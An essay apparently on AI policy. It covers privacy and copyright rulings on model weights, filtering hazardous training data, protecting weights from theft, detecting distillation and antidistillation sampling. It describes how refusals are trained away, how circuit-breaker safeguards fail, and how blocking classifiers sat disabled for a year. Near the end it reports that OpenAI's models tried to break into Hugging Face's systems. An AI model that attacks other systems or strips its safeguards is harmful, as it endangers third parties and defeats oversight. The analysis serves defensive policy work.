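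The company might also send a student model. If it trained the student only on anonymous synthetic emails, that training added no personal data, and the EDPB's opinion covers only models trained on personal data. The company would have to test the student like any other model if the synthetic emails retained some real details, or if it used soft distillation on the real emails. In soft distillation, the student would be trained on the real emails directly, even if it memorised fewer of them than its teacher.

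No authority appears to have ruled on whether a distilled student model is personal data. The experiments suggest that a student would often qualify as anonymous more easily than its teacher, but they don't justify assuming so. Lu and colleagues found evidence of a teacher's confidential data in students that had not been trained on it, and the EDPB treats such inferences as a possible route to identification.

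### South Korea and the United States

In April 2025, South Korea's data protection authority found that DeepSeek's chatbot service had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The finding concerned data from people using the service, not the contents of DeepSeek's weights. Someone who downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on their own computer can use it without sending their prompts to anyone.

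The US Justice Department addresses what a model has memorised more directly. Its rules forbid American companies to supply large collections of sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) describes the American subsidiary of a company based in one of these countries. The subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The chatbot can reproduce the health data with the right prompt, although this isn't its main purpose.

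The department treats the sale to the parent as illegal because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could obtain the data. It doesn't discuss whether the chatbot's weights store personal data or whether tokens refer to anyone. Its example covers only remote access, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly to the weights, because anyone who received the weight file could prompt the same model as often as they liked, without the subsidiary's filters or knowledge.

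## What courts have said about copies inside weights

Copyright courts have faced much the same question as the data protection authorities. Copyright owners can control copies of their work, so it matters whether a weight file is a copy of anything in its training data. Two courts ruled on this a week apart in November 2025. The English High Court found no copies in an image model, while the Munich Regional Court found copies of the lyrics to nine songs in two text models.

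### Getty's claim about imported weights

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, alleging that Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty photographs without permission. Stable Diffusion generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until the picture fits the user's prompt.

The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Getty dropped most of its copyright case before closing arguments. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing images. The remaining copyright claim was about import.

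The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes it unlawful to import an "article" for business, or to sell or distribute one, if the person doing so knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy" of a work. An imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". Getty argued that the weights met this definition. People in Britain downloaded them from Hugging Face, and Stability could not have made them without copying the photographs onto its computers for training. Getty did not argue that the weights contained any of the photographs.

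Stability replied that an article must be a physical object. The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed. The Act treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying, and she saw no reason to exclude cloud storage just because nobody had invented it in 1988. If only physical objects counted, these rules would not protect authors when someone copied a work and dealt in it electronically. A weight file can therefore be an article, so anyone who sends infringing files into Britain over the internet cannot rely on the defence that the files are not physical objects.

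### Why Getty still lost

Stability's second argument succeeded. The judge held that an infringing copy must be a copy, or at least have contained one at some point. She relied on a 2004 case about a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy only during that time. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy, even briefly. Stability had stored the photographs on other machines, and training on them had only adjusted the weights.

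Getty's reading has some support in the wording, which refers to how an article was made and doesn't expressly require it to contain the work. But the reading is so broad that if a historian illegally photocopied a library book while writing her own, her book would be an infringing copy of the library book even if she quoted nothing from it. The judge avoided such results by separating the process of creating the weights from the making of the file that records them. Only the making of the file counts, and that step didn't copy any photographs.

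Getty also warned that developers could avoid British copyright by training abroad and importing the trained models. The judge answered that Parliament can't have meant to stop the import of something that isn't a copy. New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash* describes the judgment as a relief for developers who train abroad, as long as their models don't store copies.

That condition matters because the evidence about storage was limited. An expert witness pointed out that one of the training datasets was about 220 terabytes and the weights only 3.44 gigabytes, so the weights could not hold all the images. As with text, the size difference doesn't rule out that they hold some. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data, and that a network can use part of its weights to memorise individual images. But nobody showed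 that Stable Diffusion had memorised a Getty photograph.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) ruled largely in GEMA's favour. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) sets out the evidence in detail.

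OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", then asked for the chorus or a particular verse. They used GPT-4 and custom versions of GPT-4o, with no web search. For five songs, ChatGPT returned so much of the original that the court had no doubt about the match. For the other four, it mixed correct passages with invented ones. It got the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" right and then made up a verse, and it correctly gave the first four lines (15 words) of "Männer".

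OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers by running its prompts several times and by telling the custom versions that they were experts on lyrics. To show how a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted its own prompt with 13 small puzzles, such as multiplying six by six or naming a machine that moves air. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because OpenAI's prompt had supplied the lyrics one word at a time, while GEMA's had supplied little more than a title.

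The court also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. This reasoning is convincing for the five songs, but less so for 15 words in which every line starts with the song's title. Asking the models for the lyrics of songs released after their training would have been a good check, as Cooper and colleagues did with books, but the court did not rely on any such comparison. Still, a model that had not been trained on "Männer" would be very unlikely to produce its first four lines.

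### Why the Munich court found a copy in the model

German law defines a reproduction as any physical fixation of a work through which people can perceive it, directly or with a device. This definition implements an EU directive that covers copying "by any means and in any form". OpenAI argued that its models contain no identifiable record of any song, only numbers that reflect patterns across the whole training set. Hamburg's data protection authority had made a similar argument about names.

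The court found it irrelevant whether the model "stores" the lyrics or "reflects" what it has learned, as long as someone can get them out. An MP3 file discards much of the original sound and is still a copy of the music. Some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. In the same way, lyrics can be fixed in weights even if nobody can point to the numbers that hold them, as long as the model's statistics make it likely to produce a recognisable version.

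OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that the exception applies to AI training in principle. It covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a dataset, since these only serve the later analysis. It doesn't cover a copy that remains in the weights, because that copy serves no further analysis. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works at all. The case did not depend on this last point, but it would affect nearly every large language model.

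The judgment prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, from reproducing them or making them available in ChatGPT's answers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers because such simple prompts had produced them. OpenAI also owes damages, but the amount has not yet been set. The court found the company at least negligent because it had known about memorisation since 2021, when Carlini and colleagues published their work on GPT-2.

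### Facts, statutes and the idea of storage

| | Getty Images v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Images | Text |
| Evidence that the model held the works | None, and Getty did not allege it | Answers to simple prompts |
| Legal question | Are the weights an imported infringing copy? | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics in the models? |
| Test for a copy | The article must have contained the work at some point | Someone must be able to get the work out |
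| Result | No copy | Copies of all nine lyrics |

Most of the difference between the two rulings comes from the facts. Getty asked the court to treat the weights as an infringing copy without claiming that they contained its photographs, while GEMA showed that the models could reproduce its lyrics. A British claim about Llama 3.1 70B, which can generate nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, would be much harder to defend against than Getty's claim about Stable Diffusion. The English judge's reasoning would help the claimant, because under it a file that contains a copy can be an infringing article.

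Differences between the statutes explain less of why the two cases came out differently. Getty had to use the import rules because Stability trained the model abroad, and those rules require proof of what the importer knew. GEMA could rely on the basic right to control copying and didn't have to prove an import. But the two definitions of copying are similar, and both courts cited the same EU judgment, which treats saving a work in cloud storage as a reproduction. If a weight file contains a work, anyone who downloads the file in Britain also makes a new copy there and infringes regardless of what they knew.

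The English and German courts may also disagree about storage. The English judge described Stable Diffusion's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". OpenAI made nearly the same argument in Munich and lost. If an English court accepted that argument even for a model that recites a whole song, English and German law would differ. The English judgment doesn't go that far, because the parties agreed that the model did not store the works.

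### Appeals and later cases

Both cases went to appeal. In December 2025, the same English judge gave Getty permission to challenge her interpretation of "infringing copy". In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she called this a new and important point of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ, and said it could affect software generally. She refused Stability permission to appeal against her finding that early versions of its model had infringed Getty's trade marks by generating Getty watermarks. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet.

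The German appeal is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. German legal scholars disagree about whether a model can contain a reproduction, and Förster (2026), a law professor, notes that some agree with the judgment. GEMA has also sued Suno, whose model generates music. Henneberg (2026), in *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)*, describes a March 2026 hearing before the judge who had presided over the OpenAI case. The court listened to six original songs alongside the model's versions. In April, Förster listed the Suno case as pending.

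The EU Court of Justice could settle the question for Germany. A Hungarian court sent it a case on AI and copyright, C-250/25, in April 2025. GEMA wanted the Munich court to refer questions too, partly because it thought the Hungarian court had described the technology imprecisely. The Munich court refused because it had no doubt about what EU law means by reproduction. A ruling from the EU court would bind German courts, while English courts could consider it but would not have to follow it.

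### One weight file for London and Munich

Suppose an American company trains a text model at home and sends the same weight file to business customers in London and Munich. What the two judgments mean for it depends on what the file can produce:

| What the model can do | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| It produces no recognisable part of any training work | Not an infringing copy, unless Getty wins its appeal | No copy in the model |
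| It recites a song when given the title | Untested, but probably an infringing copy | A copy, on the Munich court's reasoning |
| It holds a passage that only someone with the weights can detect | Untested | Arguably a copy |

The last row covers memorised passages that the model is too unlikely to produce for any user to see. LG München I wrote that a reproduction can exist even if making it perceptible requires full access to the weights. But it also described the lyrics as fixed because the model was likely to produce them, and that reasoning doesn't fit a passage the model is unlikely to produce. A rights holder with the file could still find such a passage, so a court may well have to decide which statement matters more.

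A company sending one file to both countries would have to meet the stricter standard, which for now is Germany's. It could remove duplicates before training, test the finished model with song titles and the openings of well-known books, and buy licences for works the model can reproduce. Filtering the model's answers would not be enough, because the Munich order treats the copy in the model as a separate infringement. Fixing a trained model is also difficult. OpenAI told the court that nobody can yet make a model unlearn a particular text, and the court replied that OpenAI could have trained a new model in the year since GEMA's warning letter.

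Test results also affect whether the company can later claim ignorance. If it finds that the model recites a song and ships the file anyway, it has reason to believe it is sending an infringing copy to London. Not testing offers little protection in Germany, where the court treated published research on memorisation as sufficient warning.

The company could instead keep the weights in the United States and sell remote access. GEMA's case involved models on servers in several European countries, including Germany, and the court applied German law because GEMA sought protection there. If no copy of the weights were in Germany, a claim about the model's contents would be harder to bring under German law. The company would still be liable for lyrics in the answers its German customers receive, but it could filter the lyrics out.

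### Students trained only on outputs

Neither judgment treats a student model as a copy merely because its teacher trained on copyrighted works. Under the English reasoning, even the teacher is not an infringing copy unless it has at some point contained one, and the student is further removed from those works. A win for Getty on appeal would have only a limited effect on student models, because Getty's argument depends on copying done while making the weights. If the teacher's answers reproduce no protected work, the student's developer copies none by training on them.

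The Munich court's test is whether a model can produce the work, and the court did not make the result depend on how memorisation works. A student model that outputs the lyrics of "Atemlos" when prompted would therefore contain a copy, whether the lyrics came from a website or from another model's answers. It would not contain a copy of a song that only its teacher had memorised.

Whether distillation copies a work into the student depends on whether the teacher wrote the work out, since a student can memorise passages that appear in its teacher's answers. A dataset containing such passages is a problem even before training, because the Munich court treated lyrics saved in ChatGPT's chat history as reproductions in their own right. A developer that deletes the passages from the dataset would still need to test the finished student, which may have memorised other songs in its own pre-training.

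## Where a capability can still be contained

Export rules, privacy law and copyright mainly restrain companies that intend to obey them. Developers also need technical barriers to keep a dangerous capability from anyone else. They can change the training data, protect the weight file, decide not to publish it, or limit the answers that customers receive. Only changes to the training data keep working after the weights are public.

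### Leaving hazardous text out of training

A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training, so that the model never learns what they contain. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology. They targeted knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, and designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data.
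2. A small classifier reads the other documents and removes those it rates as hazardous, which spares ordinary biology that uses the same words.

About 92% of documents passed the word check, so the classifier had few to process, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For most of the data, O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document that failed the word check, which is stricter than this design requires.

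The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option test of this knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

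In a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues checked whether someone with the weights could restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. It soon failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

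Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research, but not for a well-funded attacker. The added text came to less than 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, and a run took about 17 hours on two chips. Filtering means an attacker has to find suitable text and train the model for longer to restore the knowledge, but a government could probably do both.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

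O'Brien and colleagues think this gap matters less than it seems, because anyone who can find the passage can read it without a model. That argument is fair for a single fact, but weaker for a highly capable model that could combine dozens of papers and explain where an experiment went wrong. The gap is even useful to a provider that keeps its weights private, because the provider could filter the model and let only approved researchers look up the missing material.

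Filtering training data works better for some subjects than others. Specialised facts about viruses appear in a small share of documents, but skill at cyberattacks grows out of general programming, which a developer can't filter out entirely if the model is meant for programmers. The filter must also cover synthetic data, because a model that never trained on hazardous papers could still learn their content from a teacher model that did. Several leading companies have said that they filter their training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had published precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. For a model that already exists, unlearning followed by distillation can give similar resistance.

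### Protecting the weight file from theft

RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of protection for weight files. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates. Level 4 is meant to stop most routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 is meant to stop most of their top-priority operations.

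In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites two unnamed people who rate both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. By either account, neither company can reliably keep out a government's best hackers.

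Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report. The company excluded states with previously unknown hacking methods and wrote that no leading developer could stop them. Its defences include limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. When it introduced a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies.

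Theft would also undo containment elsewhere, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights and someone who stole Fable's file would also have Mythos. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as the company makes distillation and false accounts harder to use, since someone with the stolen file would need neither.

People can also gain unauthorized access to a capability without copying the model's weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which was then closed to the public. According to rud.is, they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the weights.

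### What a developer gives up by publishing

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them, and the developer loses every control it has over customers with remote access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible". Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

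According to UK AISI, anyone who has a model's weights can often easily train away its refusals, but attackers may not need to. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's tasks, mostly in one area, but the refusals did not persist. Kimi K3 attempted every attack that UK AISI and CAISI set it, despite its safeguards.

### Testing for the worst case before release

Since refusals don't last, a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it could do without them. To find out, developers usually do what an attacker would. They remove the refusals from a private copy, train it to be as good as possible at the dangerous task, and let it use tools such as web search. They then compare what the copy can do with what people can already get from other models.

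Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI specially trained copies of them and tested their skill in biology and cyberattacks. The copies scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its high-risk threshold, and added little to what other open-weight models could do. OpenAI concluded that it could release the weights.

Tests like this one are much more informative than asking a model dangerous questions and counting refusals. But a developer can't try every method that others may invent later, and it is judging its own product. Comparing each release with existing open models also allows the total risk to keep growing, because every release can pass if it adds only a little to the last. A fixed limit on what a published model may do would avoid that.

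Outsiders, too, can sometimes test a model before its weights are released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service eleven days before its promised deadline for releasing the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI published their test results in between. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests, and they had no authority to delay a Chinese company's release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn if a review misses something.

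### Watching how customers use a model

A company that keeps its weights private still has to stop customers from copying a capability by training other models on its model's answers. Anthropic warns that models built by such unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's restrictions on weapons and cyberattacks.

Providers can monitor for customers who behave like distillers. In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend checking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The agencies also want providers to share their findings, because distillers spread their requests over several companies and switch automatically when one blocks them.

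Nobody has published a figure for how much distillation this prevents. Anthropic has found tens of thousands of accounts, but Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the public reports that providers mostly detect distillation after they have sent the answers. A provider can learn little from a single request, since a researcher and a distiller may ask for the same proof, but it can learn much more from a thousand related requests if it can tell that they belong together.

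False alarms limit how aggressively a provider can act against distillers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. The detector will flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so about four in five flagged accounts will be innocent. Manual review could separate the two groups, but more slowly than a distiller can open new accounts.

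Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. The company argues that it can recognise some attacks only by looking across many requests, and it has caught several that way. A hospital or bank with strict rules on data may have to choose a weaker model or another provider.

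### Withholding the reasoning

Most providers now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic now also hides many of the short comments Fable 5 writes between its actions during long tasks, and instead shows briefer paraphrases written by a smaller model.

Anthropic tested the two measures by fine-tuning other models on real transcripts. According to rud.is, these models improved clearly less at coding and cyberattacks, while results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the measures "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

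Javaheri and colleagues give a reason for caution about even the good results. Anthropic measured its students straight after distillation, but a serious competitor would go on to reinforcement learning. When Javaheri's team added that step, students trained only on summaries and answers did about as well in mathematics as students trained on the full reasoning. This held for text from both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The students had only 3 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to larger models or longer tasks, but it suggests that withholding the reasoning delays a capable distiller very little.

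Seeing only a summary of the model's reasoning prevents honest customers from checking how it reached its answer, which matters most to people who use the model for research or need to find out why it failed. Summaries also benefit these customers because they are less likely to reveal passwords and other secrets that appear in the full reasoning.

### Altering the answers

The American agencies also recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. They give no measurements of the effect, and they note in their advisory that distillers already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures.

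Altering answers could seriously harm honest users. Unlike a customer whose account is closed by mistake, one who receives slightly worse answers may never know there is anything to complain about. With the detector in the example above, four in five of the people getting altered answers would be innocent, and some might be using those answers in medicine or engineering. A provider that alters answers would do better to leave the substance correct and change only what makes the text useful for training.

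Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way of doing roughly that for every customer. Their method changes how the teacher picks each token. At a temperature of 1, it replaces the teacher's probability *p*(*i*) for token *i* with

$$q(i) = \frac{p(i)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(i)}}{\sum_j p(j)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(j)}}$$

Here Δ(*i*) estimates how much a student would be harmed by training on that token, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't have the student, so it estimates the harm with a small model of its own:

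1. It calculates which slight change to the small model's weights would make it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.
2. It makes a second copy with that change.
3. Before each token, it compares the two copies. A token to which the damaged copy gives a higher probability gets a positive Δ.

Training a student on such a token raises the token's probability, which tends to move the student's weights in the damaging direction. Suppose the teacher would write "so" with a probability of 60% and "thus" with 40%, and that *λ*Δ is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus". The adjusted probabilities are about 48% for "so" and 52% for "thus". Either word makes a sensible sentence, but over thousands of tokens these changes make the text less useful for training a student.

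In the experiment, the small model and the student came from different companies, so the provider didn't need to guess the student's design correctly. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems on a mathematics test, while students trained on its text did worse than if they had not trained on it. Simply making the teacher's choices more random harmed students as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

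The defence still weakens the teacher considerably. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) puts the loss of accuracy at 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher, and every paying customer gets the less accurate teacher. The student's loss can also be temporary. Javaheri and colleagues tested three versions of a teacher, with relative performance reduced by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the first two versions had almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher. The damage persisted only with the third version, which was nearly useless to everyone. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company whose customers can go to a competitor.

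### Blocking a single subject

Providers have had more success withholding particular capabilities, since a rival can't train its model on answers it never receives. Fable 5 blocks many requests about cyberattacks, and Javaheri and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported this foiled a rival's attempt to use the model to improve its own cyber skills.

Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks is consistent with this, though blocked answers may explain only part of it. The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off. Even with blocking, student models can still learn some harmful skill from answers that pass the safeguards.

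Restrictions also hinder people with a good reason to ask, such as a security engineer testing an employer's network. A provider can reduce this problem by giving vetted customers a less restricted version of the model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

Blocks also work only when they are switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran a service for people who rate its models' answers, and the classifiers that block dangerous biology were off. About 50,000 people used the service, in about 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed the problem because the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have caught. rud.is reports that a later search of the surviving transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

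### How far open models trail closed ones

If none of these barriers can keep a capability in for good, they may still keep it in for a while. The time available depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, and AISI has made its own:

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
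| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but on a long attack against a simulated network it matched only one from November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. Epoch's later figure may mean that it has stopped closing, though the two organisations use different tests. AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would soon repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

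The choice of test also affects estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to what users would notice on unfamiliar work. All these estimates start from a closed model's release, but its developer may have been using it privately for months by then.

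### What a few months can buy

Let *L* be the lag with distillation and *L*<sub>0</sub> the lag without it. If a barrier removes a share *b* of the help that distillation gives, then

$$\text{months bought} = b\,(L_0 - L)$$

Nobody has measured *L*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose that open models trail closed ones by 6 months in cyberattacks and would trail by 9 without distillation. Suppose also that companies need 8 months to find and repair the flaws that a new closed model can exploit.

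| Help removed | Lag | Months bought | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| One third | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A leaky barrier can therefore be worth having, and making a fairly good one perfect may add nothing. If repairs took two years, though, even a perfect barrier would leave 15 months of exposure instead of 18. Each new capability would reach open models up to three months later, but those models wouldn't fall further behind with each generation.

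Defenders may not be able to use the time, because finding a flaw early helps little if the fix then takes weeks to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

### Who benefits from the delay and who pays

AISI's main argument for delay is that while the strongest models are closed, defenders can use them to prepare for attackers who will later have similar models without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the time this way by giving selected partners early access to a model so that they could secure important software before any general release.

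In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) is more doubtful about broad controls. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also argues that ending the Chinese campaigns would only slow the companies behind them, and that models nobody could distil would protect two or three large American companies and hurt every smaller developer. He would instead punish fraud, such as the industrial-scale use of false accounts.

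His first objection is strong against a legal ban but weaker against technical barriers, which only have to slow copying. His point about smaller developers applies to both. Both would also hurt people who rely on open models for ordinary reasons. They can run such a model privately, adapt it, and know that nobody will withdraw it. They also save money. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

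Some of those people are defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight off OpenAI's models when they tried to break into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, calls this claim overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. His objection supports delay only for hospitals that can get help from the closed models in the meantime.

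The value of delaying a capability's spread depends largely on who can use the model during the delay. A hospital in an allied country gains nothing from six months of secrecy if it can't use the model that finds the flaws. The American order of June 2026 had this fault, since it cut off Britain's AI Security Institute along with everyone else. Blocking answers about writing attacks, while giving vetted defenders at home and abroad the full model, would keep most of the benefit. It would also harm ordinary users far less than giving everyone worse answers or banning foreign access.
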